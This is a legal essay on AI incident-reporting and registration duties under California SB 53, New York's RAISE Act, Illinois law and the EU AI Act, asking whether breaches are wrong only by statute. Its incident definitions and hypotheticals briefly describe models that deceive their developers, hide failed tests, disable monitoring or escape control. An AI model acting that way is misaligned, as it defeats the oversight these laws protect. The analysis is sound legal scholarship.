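# AI incident reporting and registration as offences wrong only by statute: moral salience, strict liability and compliance

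## Offences that are wrong only by statute, and the AI duties compared with them

Criminal law covers both conduct that is wrong in itself and conduct that is wrong only because a statute forbids it. Assault is of the first kind, since hitting a stranger would be wrong even in a country with no statute against it. Advising investors without registering is of the second kind. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids many professional advisers to do business until they have registered with a regulator. An adviser who ignores this rule may still have given every client honest and careful advice, and without the Act it would be hard to say what that adviser did wrong.

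Lawyers distinguish conduct that is wrong in itself (*malum in se*), such as assault, from conduct that is wrong only because a law forbids it (*malum prohibitum*, plural *mala prohibita*), such as unregistered advising.

The companies that build the largest AI models now have many duties that at first sight resemble the adviser's. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union variously require them to register, publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the authorities. A company that files a week late has broken the law, but it is less obvious whether it has done anything else wrong. If people are less likely to obey rules when breaking them does not seem immoral, AI reporting laws may get less compliance than their drafters expect.

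A regulatory offence is the breach of a rule that serves a regulatory scheme, such as licensing, reporting or recordkeeping. Many regulatory offences are mala prohibita, but a factory that poisons a river may commit a regulatory offence and also do something wrong in itself. A procedural duty is a duty to file, register, publish, report or keep records, as distinct from a duty to make a product safe. A civil penalty is a fine that the state can impose without a criminal conviction.

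The three American state laws attach only civil penalties to the AI duties, so nobody goes to prison or acquires a criminal record under them. Strictly speaking, then, a missed AI filing is not a criminal offence, and criminal law theory about mala prohibita applies to it only by analogy.

### Blackstone's line and the trouble with it

The Latin terms are older than William Blackstone, but his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) gave the distinction its best-known form. Blackstone separated natural duties, which bind everyone even without legislation, from positive duties, which exist because Parliament created them. Murder breaches a natural duty, while killing a hare without the qualification that the game laws demanded, or possessing a partridge in August, breaches only a positive one. Blackstone thought a citizen could, in good conscience, either obey a law of this second kind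 or break it and accept the penalty.

Blackstone allowed a choice between obeying and paying the penalty only where the forbidden thing is a matter of indifference in itself and the penalty makes up for the inconvenience. In his view, disobedience that also causes some public mischief or private injury offends conscience in the ordinary way. A company's lawyers might well like the idea of such a choice, since it makes a capped fine look more like a price than a condemnation. But Blackstone's condition matters a good deal for incident reports, because a late report about a dangerous model can leave other people exposed to the danger.

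Many lawyers have doubted that conduct wrong in itself can be cleanly separated from conduct wrong only by statute. Jeremy Bentham, who had heard Blackstone lecture at Oxford, mocked the distinction as pretty-sounding Latin that meant nothing. A single rule can cover both kinds of conduct. A 30 mph speed limit prohibits driving at 34 on an empty road at dawn, which does little wrong beyond breaking the limit, but it also prohibits driving at 60 past a school, which is wrong on any view. Moral philosophers have also argued that an arbitrary rule can solve a real problem, such as which side of the road to drive on, and that once people rely on the rule, ignoring it endangers them.

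So "wrong only by statute" probably describes particular features of a rule better than it describes a whole statute. The AI laws support this, since nearly all of them mix wrongs that exist only by statute with wrongs in themselves within a few lines.

### What the AI laws require

California acted first. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text uses much of California's wording. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis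 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing the same core regulatory template.

The template has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had gross revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead covers providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk". It separately covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring or build into regulated products.

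The state entries in the table below follow the statutory texts. The California entries use *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The New York entries use the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entries use the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, along with the earlier engrossed bill, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for the definitions and the framework and audit duties. The fines on EU model providers follow the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

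| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger and deadline | Mental element in the text | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Standing duty; yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | None stated | $1M per violation | 1 Jan 2026 |
| California: transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | None stated | $1M per violation, large developers only | 1 Jan 2026 |
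| California: incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None stated, but the clock starts at discovery | $1M per violation, large developers only | 1 Jan 2026 |
| New York: framework and transparency report | As in California | As in California | None stated | $1M, then $3M for each later violation; large developers only | 1 Jan 2027 |
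| New York: incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | None stated beyond the trigger | $1M, then $3M; large developers only | 1 Jan 2027 |
| New York: disclosure statement (in effect, registration) | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewal every two years or on a change | None stated | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid assessments | 1 Jan 2027 |
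| Illinois: framework and yearly independent audit | Large frontier developers | Standing duty; new entrants get 90 days before the audit duty begins | None stated | $1M, then $3M | 1 Jan 2028 |
| Illinois: incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | None stated beyond the trigger | $1M, then $3M; large developers only | Apparently 1 Jan 2027 |
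| Illinois: disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before operating in the state; yearly renewal | None stated | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid assessments | 1 Jan 2027 |
| EU: notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models | Two weeks after the model meets the criterion, or after the provider knows that it will | Intent or negligence | €15M or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 Aug 2025; fines from 2 Aug 2026 |
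| EU: public summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | When the model goes on the market | Intent or negligence | As above | 2 Aug 2025; older models by 2 Aug 2027 |
| EU: serious-incident report (models) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Intent or negligence | As above | 2 Aug 2025; fines from 2 Aug 2026 |
| EU: serious-incident report (systems) | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A factor in the fine, not a condition of it | €15M or 3% for the duties listed in Article 99; national rules for the rest | With the high-risk rules: 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 |
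| EU: entry in the database of high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems, and some who judge their system not high-risk | Before the system goes on the market | As above | As above | As above |

It is unclear when Illinois's duty to report incidents begins. Davis Wright Tremaine list it among the duties that start in 2028, but the reporting section of the enacted text has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, Illinois officials need not publish their first annual summary of incidents until January 2029, two years after the Act takes effect, which fits a 2028 start better. California and New York each allow one year. It is safer for developers to assume the earlier date.

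The duty to file a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois is the closest to the unregistered adviser's duty to register. A large developer must give its names, addresses, significant owners and three contact people, and must pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Without a current statement on file, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Officials then publish a list of the companies that have filed. Nothing on the form concerns the safety of any model. The daily penalty of $1,000 adds up to $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general might also treat a missing statement as a missing document and seek the $1 million penalty, since both acts preserve other penalties alongside the daily one.

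California has no such register. Its large developers instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They do so every three months by default, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office. In New York and Illinois, the regulator must agree to any other schedule.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

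All three state laws use the same list of four events that a developer must report. The list depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

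With that in place, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

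The first three require that harm has already happened, which leaves out some events that most people would expect on such a list. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody has been harmed, the theft is not a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. The whistleblower chapter of California's act uses a wider definition, which also covers a weight theft that causes damage to property. An employee may therefore be protected for raising an incident that the employer has no duty to report.

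Unlike the other categories, the deception category requires no injury, but it does require a judgement. A model that hides a failed test from its overseers has deceived its developer, but someone must still decide whether the episode subverted "controls or monitoring" and whether it shows a material increase in the risk of mass casualties. The developer's own employees make that decision first. Two honest companies with the same logs could reach different conclusions, and a dishonest one could easily conclude that an incident need not be reported.

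The EU's term, "serious incident", is broader. As defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, it covers any malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A single death is enough, whereas the American "catastrophic risk" requires more than fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage. In California, a single death would also qualify if it resulted from a loss of control or the theft of model weights.

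Outsiders will learn little about individual reports because California exempts them from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The yearly report may show how many incidents the Office reviewed, but its anonymity makes it little help in finding out which developers have failed to file.

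### Where fault comes in

Strict liability means liability without proof of intent, knowledge or negligence. On its face, SB 53 comes close to imposing it. A large developer that "fails to report an incident as required" is subject to a civil penalty, and no word such as *knowingly*, *wilfully* or *negligently* qualifies the failure. The text also offers no due diligence defence, which would require the accused to prove that they took all reasonable care.

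SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses a developer whose statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". It has no such excuse for missing reports, and the omission looks deliberate. The difference roughly fits the old distinction, since lying to the public, unlike filing a form late, is about as good a candidate for malum in se as corporate law offers. The omission does not settle the matter, because courts have sometimes read a fault requirement into statutes that lack one. The penalty must also depend on the severity of the violation, which gives a judge some room to be lenient about an honest mistake.

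Knowledge also affects when the reporting deadline starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that does not know about it is not yet late. New York's 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

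Suppose an engineer finds logs on a Monday showing that a model switched off part of its monitoring and then lied about it. The episode meets the deception test, but the company's safety committee takes ten days to agree that it does. In California, the company could say that it discovered the *incident* only when the committee decided, which would give it until day 25 to report. A prosecutor would answer that the discovery was on Monday. New York's statute supports the prosecutor's argument, because the report was due on Thursday if Monday's logs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. New York and Illinois therefore apply something like a negligence standard, since a company can be late without ever having believed that there was anything to report. The reporting section itself doesn't require developers to look for incidents in any of the three states. That duty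 comes only from the safety framework, which has to describe how the company identifies incidents.

The EU AI Act requires fault in its penalty clause. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if it finds that the provider "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act, withheld documents or access, or ignored a measure the Commission had requested. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The text differs clearly from California's, but the difference may be modest in practice. A provider that knows how much computation it used but forgets to notify the Commission within two weeks will have trouble showing that it was not negligent. The fault requirement would make a difference in more unusual cases, such as when a provider relied on a contractor's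 careful but mistaken estimate.

The EU also applied its fault rule only to some companies. Fines for high-risk systems come under Article 99, which, as set out in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, penalises "non-compliance" with a list of provisions without requiring intent or negligence. A later paragraph requires authorities to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent when they decide whether to fine and how much. The regulation therefore makes fault a condition for fining one group of companies but only a factor to weigh for another, and the text gives no obvious moral reason for the difference.

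### Duties without penalties

California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer". A start-up that trains a model above the threshold and has revenue of $400 million or less must therefore report within 15 days, but faces no penalty under the chapter for failing to do so. New York and Illinois have the same gap. The acts preserve remedies under other laws, so an attorney general might be able to use those, and employees of smaller developers who report a violation still have whistleblower protection.

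This gap seems to be deliberate. In the findings at the head of SB 53, the legislature wrote of avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, while acknowledging that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The gap also makes it easier to study whether people obey rules that carry little moral weight. Smaller developers have no fine to fear under these acts, so if they report, they do so because they think they should, or because customers, investors or employees expect it.

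For large developers, maximum penalties are much higher in the EU than under the US state laws. At a turnover of 500 million, in euros or dollars, the EU's 3% comes to 15 million, fifteen times California's cap for one violation. At 50 billion, it comes to 1.5 billion. The state caps do not rise with a company's turnover, though penalties for separate violations can add up. The same $1 million cap applies to a missing web page and to a concealed incident that killed someone, and only the severity clause distinguishes between them.

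### What the EU postponed and what it kept

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The main change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry. The recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

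Under the original Act, a provider whose system falls in a listed high-risk area, but who concludes that it is not high-risk, must still register it in the public database. This duty has a stronger purpose than most filing rules, because without the entry nobody outside the company would know there was a self-assessment to check. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have dropped the duty. The final text appears to keep it in a modified form; Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists changes to the registration requirement, rather than its repeal, among the regulation's effects. The duty depends on the classification rules, so in practice it will probably apply only from the later dates, as they do.

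The delays did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. But the omnibus enlarged the role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

The same document also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to take measures that support such understanding, on the ground that the stricter version burdened smaller firms. It also prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual images of children. Its recitals describe the non-consensual images as sexual violence and abuse. Nobody proposed delaying these prohibitions until technical standards were ready. Fines are higher for prohibited practices, at up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, than for breaches of the listed compliance duties, at up to €15 million or 3%. The recitals also allow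 for member states to attach penalties "of a criminal nature" to the prohibitions, and require those states to respect the rule against punishing the same conduct twice. The legislators therefore treated the two kinds of rule quite differently, although they did not use the terms "malum in se" or "malum prohibitum".

### Conventional numbers and real harms

Some features of the AI duties could plainly have been different, most clearly the compute threshold. The three states use 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ and lets a provider argue that its model is an exception. No moral fact distinguishes the two numbers. California's act also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether companies can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Those are good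 administrative reasons for choosing a bright line.

The revenue threshold is conventional in the same way, and so is the renewal period, which is one year in Illinois and two in New York for nearly the same form. The ordinary deadline for incident reports is also conventional. It is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, so a developer that reports on the tenth day complies with California's law but breaks New York's. All three states can also let a developer satisfy the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if officials designate one, which suggests that the duty's value does not lie in the particular form or office.

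Other features of these duties concern harms that matter without any statute. Three of the four incident categories depend on death, injury or catastrophic damage. The 24-hour rule applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. It is less formal than the ordinary rule, requiring the developer to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. This is close to a plain duty to warn. The 24-hour rule is also identical in all three states, although their ordinary deadlines differ. This suggests that legislators saw less room for disagreement about warning people in danger than about filing periods, but only weakly, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems are also shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of infrastructure.

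Some duties fall between the two. A large developer in the three states must write and publish its own safety framework, and it incurs a penalty if it fails to follow it. The law leaves much of the content open, so the framework is largely a matter of convention. Yet a company that publicly promises to test its models for weapons-related abilities and then skips the tests has broken its word as well as a statute. The EU's training summary is a milder case. Copyright holders and others can use it to see what went into a model, and whether failing to publish it wrongs anyone probably depends on what they were entitled to know.

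If this sorting is roughly right, the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois fit the category of malum prohibitum well, and the duty to warn of imminent danger hardly fits it at all. The ordinary incident report partly fits, because it concerns real danger but its exact deadline is set by statute.

Reading statutes and legal and moral arguments can do much to settle whether breaches of the AI duties are wrong only by statute. Finding out whether that classification predicts how companies behave takes experiments, surveys and the records of industries that have had reporting duties for longer, because a company's staff might ignore a rule they think important if the fine is small, or follow a trivial one if a compliance department has put it on a checklist. Even if filing rules are obeyed less, the AI laws could still work, because inspections, larger fines, strict liability, leniency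 for companies that come forward, or more respect for the regulator might make up the difference. Whether they do depends on how each affects firms' behaviour, and in particular on whether anyone would notice a missing report.

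## Arguments on whether breaking a filing rule is a moral wrong

Suppose three large developers operate frontier models in New York in 2027, and each breaks the RAISE Act in a different way.

- The *unregistered developer* never files a disclosure statement. It otherwise tests its models thoroughly, follows its published safety framework and reports incidents on time.
- The *late developer* finds that a model has deceived its staff and switched off part of their monitoring, in a way that meets the statutory definition of an incident. Nobody comes to harm, and engineers fix the problem the same day. The company reports it after seven days instead of three.
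- The *concealing developer* loses control of a model, which injures someone. The company knows that several customers are still running copies and face the same danger. It tells neither the customers nor the state.

Almost everyone would blame the concealing developer, with or without a statute. Philosophers of criminal law disagree mostly about cases like the unregistered developer, which appears to have done nothing but break a rule.

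### The wrongness constraint

Under the wrongness constraint, a legislature may make conduct criminal only if the conduct is morally wrong. Lee and Sarch (2023), in *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, describe this as the traditional view. They explain that a conviction expresses society's strongest condemnation, which someone who has done nothing wrong doesn't deserve. In *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*, the philosopher Antony Duff bases the constraint on truthfulness. The state presents every crime as a wrong, so it tells a falsehood when it convicts someone whose conduct wasn't wrong.

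Mala prohibita are hard to reconcile with this principle. Lee and Sarch imagine Rhea, a chemist with decades of experience in disposing of hazardous waste. Her company starts to produce a new substance that causes burns and cancer if mishandled. Under US federal law, disposing of it without a permit carries up to five years in prison. Rhea has no patience with paperwork, so she skips the permit, but she disposes of the waste more safely than industry standards require. She has committed a crime, but it is hard to say whom she has wronged. The unregistered developer is in a very similar position.

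Lee and Sarch suggest three possible responses: giving up the constraint, giving up offences like Rhea's, or showing that skipping the permit was wrong after all.

The civil label on New York's AI penalties may not make these arguments irrelevant, though a developer's lawyer might say it does. Husak (2022), in *Six Questions About Overcriminalization*, defines punishment as the deliberate imposition of a stigmatising deprivation. On that definition, a fine is a punishment if the state means it to stigmatise, whatever the statute calls it, while a tax or a user fee is not.

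The legal scholar Jeremy Horder (2014), in *Bureaucratic 'Criminal' Law*, distinguishes penalties from fees on the ground that penalties are meant to deter. A city that wants less traffic in its centre could charge drivers to enter or fine them for entering. An official could welcome more drivers paying the charge, since they would bring in more money for the environment, but an official who welcomed more fines for the same reason would misunderstand their purpose. New York's $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement is small enough to look like a fee, but it is a penalty in Horder's sense because paying it does not buy permission to operate without a current statement. It is less clear whether it carries enough stigma to be a punishment in Husak's sense. The constraint therefore probably applies to the AI duties in a weaker form: a state that penalises a company ought to be able to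 explain what the company did wrong.

### The careful developer that never registers

Husak, the best-known sceptic about whether the state can give such an explanation, argued in 2005 that a theory built on the wrongness constraint cannot justify mala prohibita, and still describes their legitimacy as a matter of ongoing controversy. If the unregistered developer endangered no one, deceived no one and broke no promise, the only remaining complaint is that it disobeyed the law. Many philosophers deny that people have a general duty to obey every law on every occasion. If they are right, disobedience is not always wrong, and the developer may have done nothing that deserves condemnation. The doubt is stronger for the disclosure form, because nothing on it concerns safety.

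Duff accepts that such conduct would be innocent if there were no law at all. But the constraint, as Duff reads it, requires only that conduct be wrong before the *criminal* law applies to it. Nobody can evade tax in a country without a tax system, but once a legislature has created a reasonable one, people who don't pay are failing in a civic duty, and the state may criminalise that failure. Duff says any such rule must be well designed to serve some part of the common good and must not ask more of people than they can properly be expected to accept.

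New York's registration rule easily meets the burden condition, since it only requires very large companies to fill in a form and pay their share of the costs. It plausibly meets the common-good condition too, because officials need to know which companies to supervise and whom to call in an emergency. One missing name also leaves a large gap in a register that covers only a few companies.

This reply has a weakness that makes Rhea's case hard. A rule can be useful because people generally follow it, even if not every breach does damage. Duff has shown why New York should have a register, but it takes a further argument to show that this careful company wrongs somebody by staying off it.

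Stuart Green, a criminal law scholar, describes the same gap in *Conceptual Utility of Malum Prohibitum* (2015). Retributivists, who hold that the state should punish only blameworthy conduct, can easily explain why murder is blameworthy but have more trouble explaining why fishing without a licence is. Green has looked for familiar wrongs, such as cheating and breaking promises, in regulatory breaches. An angler who signs a licence and then exceeds the catch limit has broken a promise and taken unfair advantage of the anglers who stopped at the limit.

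The charge of cheating fits an unregistered developer fairly well, even though the developer has promised nothing. Registered companies fund the scheme through assessments. A company that never files avoids its share, and either its competitors or the public must pay the difference. A competitor could complain of this as a wrong even if the company's models were the safest in the industry. The argument would be much weaker if registration were free.

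The legal scholar Youngjae Lee argues in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality* (2021) that the wrong is the disobedience itself. Lee starts from John Rawls's idea that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions and do their part in them. Rawls's duty seems to cover every law in a just state, which Lee finds implausible. Lee therefore applies the idea case by case, as Duff does, so that disobeying a rule is culpable when that rule deserves support. Lee also notes that some reporting duties, such as the duty to declare large sums of cash at the border, penalise morally neutral conduct to expose worse conduct. Registration is partly like this, in that the state asks careful developers to identify themselves because it cannot tell in advance which developers are careless.

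American judges have disagreed about a similar question. Immigration law allows the government to deport people for some crimes of "moral turpitude", and several federal appeals courts have ruled on whether failing to register as a sex offender is one. In the cases Lee collects, the Third, Fourth and Tenth Circuits held that it is not. The Fourth Circuit said the offence did not involve "any moral value beyond the duty to obey the law". The Eighth Circuit disagreed in 2020, because the offender knowingly evades a rule that protects vulnerable people. A register of sex offenders is much more closely connected to danger than a register of AI companies, so the majority view seems to weaken the argument that failing to file a disclosure statement is a serious wrong. But moral turpitude is a demanding standard, and a court could find that a breach falls short of it and still think it mildly wrong.

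Horder is less interested in finding a hidden wrong. Most modern regulatory offences apply to businesses. Of the 440 offences the United Kingdom created in 2008, perhaps as few as 30 were aimed at private individuals. Many objections to such offences rest on the autonomy and dignity of the accused, and Horder points out that a company has neither. For example, British law requires companies, but not individuals, to keep proper accounting records. Most people would think this duty unremarkable for a company but would find it intrusive if it applied to a person's private finances.

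This is a good argument for worrying less when the state penalises a company. It does not show that the company did anything wrong, and Horder doesn't seem to think it has to. Horder still requires penalties on companies to be fair and proportionate. An employee who faces personal consequences for a missed filing could raise all the old objections, but the New York penalties apply to the developer.

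The unregistered developer probably does commit a wrong, though a minor one, mainly because it leaves others to bear the burden of the scheme and makes a small register less useful. Youngjae Lee warns in *Mala Prohibita, the Wrongfulness Constraint, and the Problem of Overcriminalization* (2022) that finding a wrong does not mean very much, because theorists now have so many ways of finding one in a regulatory breach that the wrongfulness constraint rules out few offences. How wrong a breach seems is more useful for predicting how companies behave, and ordinary people may judge that differently from philosophers.

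Breaking a filing rule could also be less wrong if other companies don't comply. Lee discusses people who park legally on a street where everyone else parks illegally, or who pay their taxes where hardly anyone does. Lee calls someone who does more than their fair share in this way a "sucker". Someone who stops complying in that situation is less culpable than someone who cheats while everyone else complies. A developer can look for its competitors' names on the published registers in New York and Illinois. California keeps incident reports confidential, so it is much harder for a company there to know whether it is the only one reporting.

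### Speeding and the late report

Some offences make an existing duty precise. Husak calls them hybrid offences, and speeding is the standard example. Drivers have a duty not to endanger other people, but "drive safely" is too vague to enforce well, so the legislature sets a speed limit.

Youngjae Lee proposes that total culpability in such cases is the sum of culpability for the badness of the act and culpability for disobeying. For example, two drivers may both know they are over the limit, but one also knows he is driving dangerously, while the other reasonably believes she is driving safely. Both are culpable for disobeying, but he is also culpable for the danger, so he deserves a harsher penalty.

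A third driver might not have noticed the limit. In Lee's view she has not disobeyed, because disobedience means knowingly going against a directive. If her driving was also safe, both parts of the sum are zero. A state that wants to penalise her under strict liability therefore needs a justification other than disobedience.

Lee and Sarch call this way of dividing up an offence illuminating, but point out that the dangerous driver may have committed two overlapping offences, dangerous driving and speeding, rather than one offence with two parts. This probably makes little difference for the AI duties, because a fair penalty has to take account of both wrongs, or both parts of the one wrong.

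Many regulatory rules combine a moral duty with a paperwork requirement. Horder's example is a 1992 British order on the transport of animals. People who carry livestock already have a duty not to make the animals suffer. For journeys of more than 24 hours, the order also requires a written plan for resting, feeding and watering the animals, and the haulier must keep a copy for six months. Horder defends this level of detail because a haulier can follow it and an inspector can check it, whereas a general ban on unnecessary suffering would leave both unsure what it required.

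Horder argues that merely having charge of certain things creates duties, whatever one's intentions. He gives the example of Frank Buckland, a Victorian student who brought a bear to Oxford and took it to wine parties. However kind his intentions, Buckland owed the bear and the other guests some care. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a model capable of mass harm has a duty to tell the people responsible for public safety when something goes badly wrong. That duty leaves unclear whom to tell and how soon, which the RAISE Act settles by naming an office and setting a deadline.

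Probably very little of the late developer's conduct breaches the older duty. A report on the seventh day was four days late in New York but would have met California's deadline, and it is hard to believe that the same delay is wrong in itself in only one of the two states. If the company knew the deadline and ignored it, it is culpable almost entirely for disobedience. If an employee miscounted the days, there was no disobedience in Lee's sense and at most some carelessness. Duff's test gives a similar result, since the deadline is reasonable and breaking it is a minor failure of civic duty. Horder notes that Duff is content with only mild condemnation for minor breaches.

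Two things count against the developer that filed late, however. The deception was harmless only in the sense that nobody came to harm. To count as an incident at all, it must have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it was more like a near miss than a paperwork lapse. The company may also be wrong to think that the danger has passed, because other developers may have models with the same fault, and the company cannot inspect those models.

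The state asks AI developers for reports because they often know better than the government what their models can do. A company might cite this knowledge as an excuse for not reporting, but it gives the company a stronger reason to report. Knowing better can be a good excuse under some other laws. A driver who knows the road well, for example, has some excuse for ignoring a cautious speed limit. Lee argues that scientists should obey export controls on military data partly because they are unlikely to know better than the government what endangers national security.

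Repetition would make the delay more serious. Horder imagines a company that negligently fails to file its accounts three times despite warnings. Each time, the directors are new and do not know about the earlier failures. Horder thinks a prosecutor could rightly call the company's conduct serious, even though no individual meant to break the law. New York's higher maximum penalty for repeat violations fits this view, although it applies even without a warning.

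### Concealment, deception and the duty to warn

All of these writers could explain what the concealing developer did wrong. It knows its customers are in danger, and a warning would let them protect themselves. A car manufacturer that discovered a lethal fault and said nothing would wrong its drivers even in a country with no product safety law. Even Husak's doubt does not apply here, because much of the wrong would remain if the developer had broken no rule.

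Lee and Sarch sort such cases by asking how much the law helps explain why the conduct is supposedly wrong. Conduct is malum prohibitum if the law plays a substantial part in that explanation, and malum in se if its part is only incidental. They apply the test to lying on an income tax form. Nobody could do that before the form existed, but lying to the government in a solemn statement was already wrong, and the form only created a new way to do it. Similarly, the RAISE Act creates a new office from which a developer can conceal information, but leaving people in danger would be wrong whether or not that office existed.

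The Act does change what people can infer from a developer's silence, though. Without a reporting law, customers can infer almost nothing. Once developers have to report by a deadline, officials may reasonably take silence to mean that nothing has happened. A company that exploits that belief comes close to lying without making a false statement. If it also files a summary that leaves out the incident, it has deceived the state outright.

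Duties to act usually restrict people's freedom more than prohibitions do, and critics of regulatory law often object to them for that reason. Horder responds by contrasting sunbathers with ship captains. Many people would object to a law that forced everyone on a beach to rescue swimmers, but maritime law has long required captains to help other ships in distress, with little controversy, because captains act in a professional role. A developer that conceals an incident has an even weaker objection than a reluctant captain, since its own model caused the danger.

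Breaches of the AI duties therefore range from malum prohibitum to malum in se. The unregistered developer's breach is close to malum prohibitum, and the concealing developer's is malum in se. The late developer's breach is closer to the unregistered developer's, even though the late developer broke the same reporting section as the concealing developer.

New York's penalties reflect part of this range. A disclosure statement filed four days late costs $4,000, while an incident report filed four days late can cost up to $1 million. The higher maximum makes sense for a duty that protects people, but it is the same whether a developer reports an incident late or conceals it.

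Green uses the term "wrongfulness conflation" for the problem of one offence covering people who have done very different things. Green's example is statutory rape, which covers both exploitative and non-exploitative sex with someone under the age of consent. Green suggests a separate, graver offence for the exploitative kind. A legislature could likewise make knowingly hiding an incident that endangers others a separate offence from reporting one late. Lee doubts that Green's remedy would work well, partly because prosecutors would let defendants plead guilty to the lesser offence. Similarly, an attorney general could accept a settlement for late reporting from an AI company that had concealed an injury.

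### When the definition leaves out dangerous events

One objection to much of this is that the legal definition of an incident identifies dangerous events rather badly, even though reports are supposed to matter morally because they warn people of danger. For example, the definition excludes the theft of a model's weights until somebody is hurt, and at least one real incident has already fallen outside it. A developer might conclude that the reporting duty is an administrative formality and that breaking it wrongs nobody.

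Legal definitions often fit the underlying danger badly, but people do not usually conclude that breaching them is blameless. Lee examines New York's drink-driving law, which sets a limit of 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Some people can drive a short, familiar route safely at that level, and few know what their level is. In one study that Lee cites, 37% of the participants who were legally too drunk to drive felt at most slightly drunk. Lee argues that driving is worst when you know that you are unsafe, less bad when you know only that you are over the limit, and least bad when you know only that you have had a few drinks. On this view, a crude definition reduces the blame for some breaches but does not remove it from all of them.

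Another difference is that the AI definition errs mostly by leaving out dangerous events, whereas the alcohol limit errs by catching some people who are safe. A law that made hospitals report deaths from one drug but not from another equally lethal one would be a bad law. Even so, a hospital that hid a death from the listed drug would have done something wrong. The objection therefore fails for AI incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic damage.

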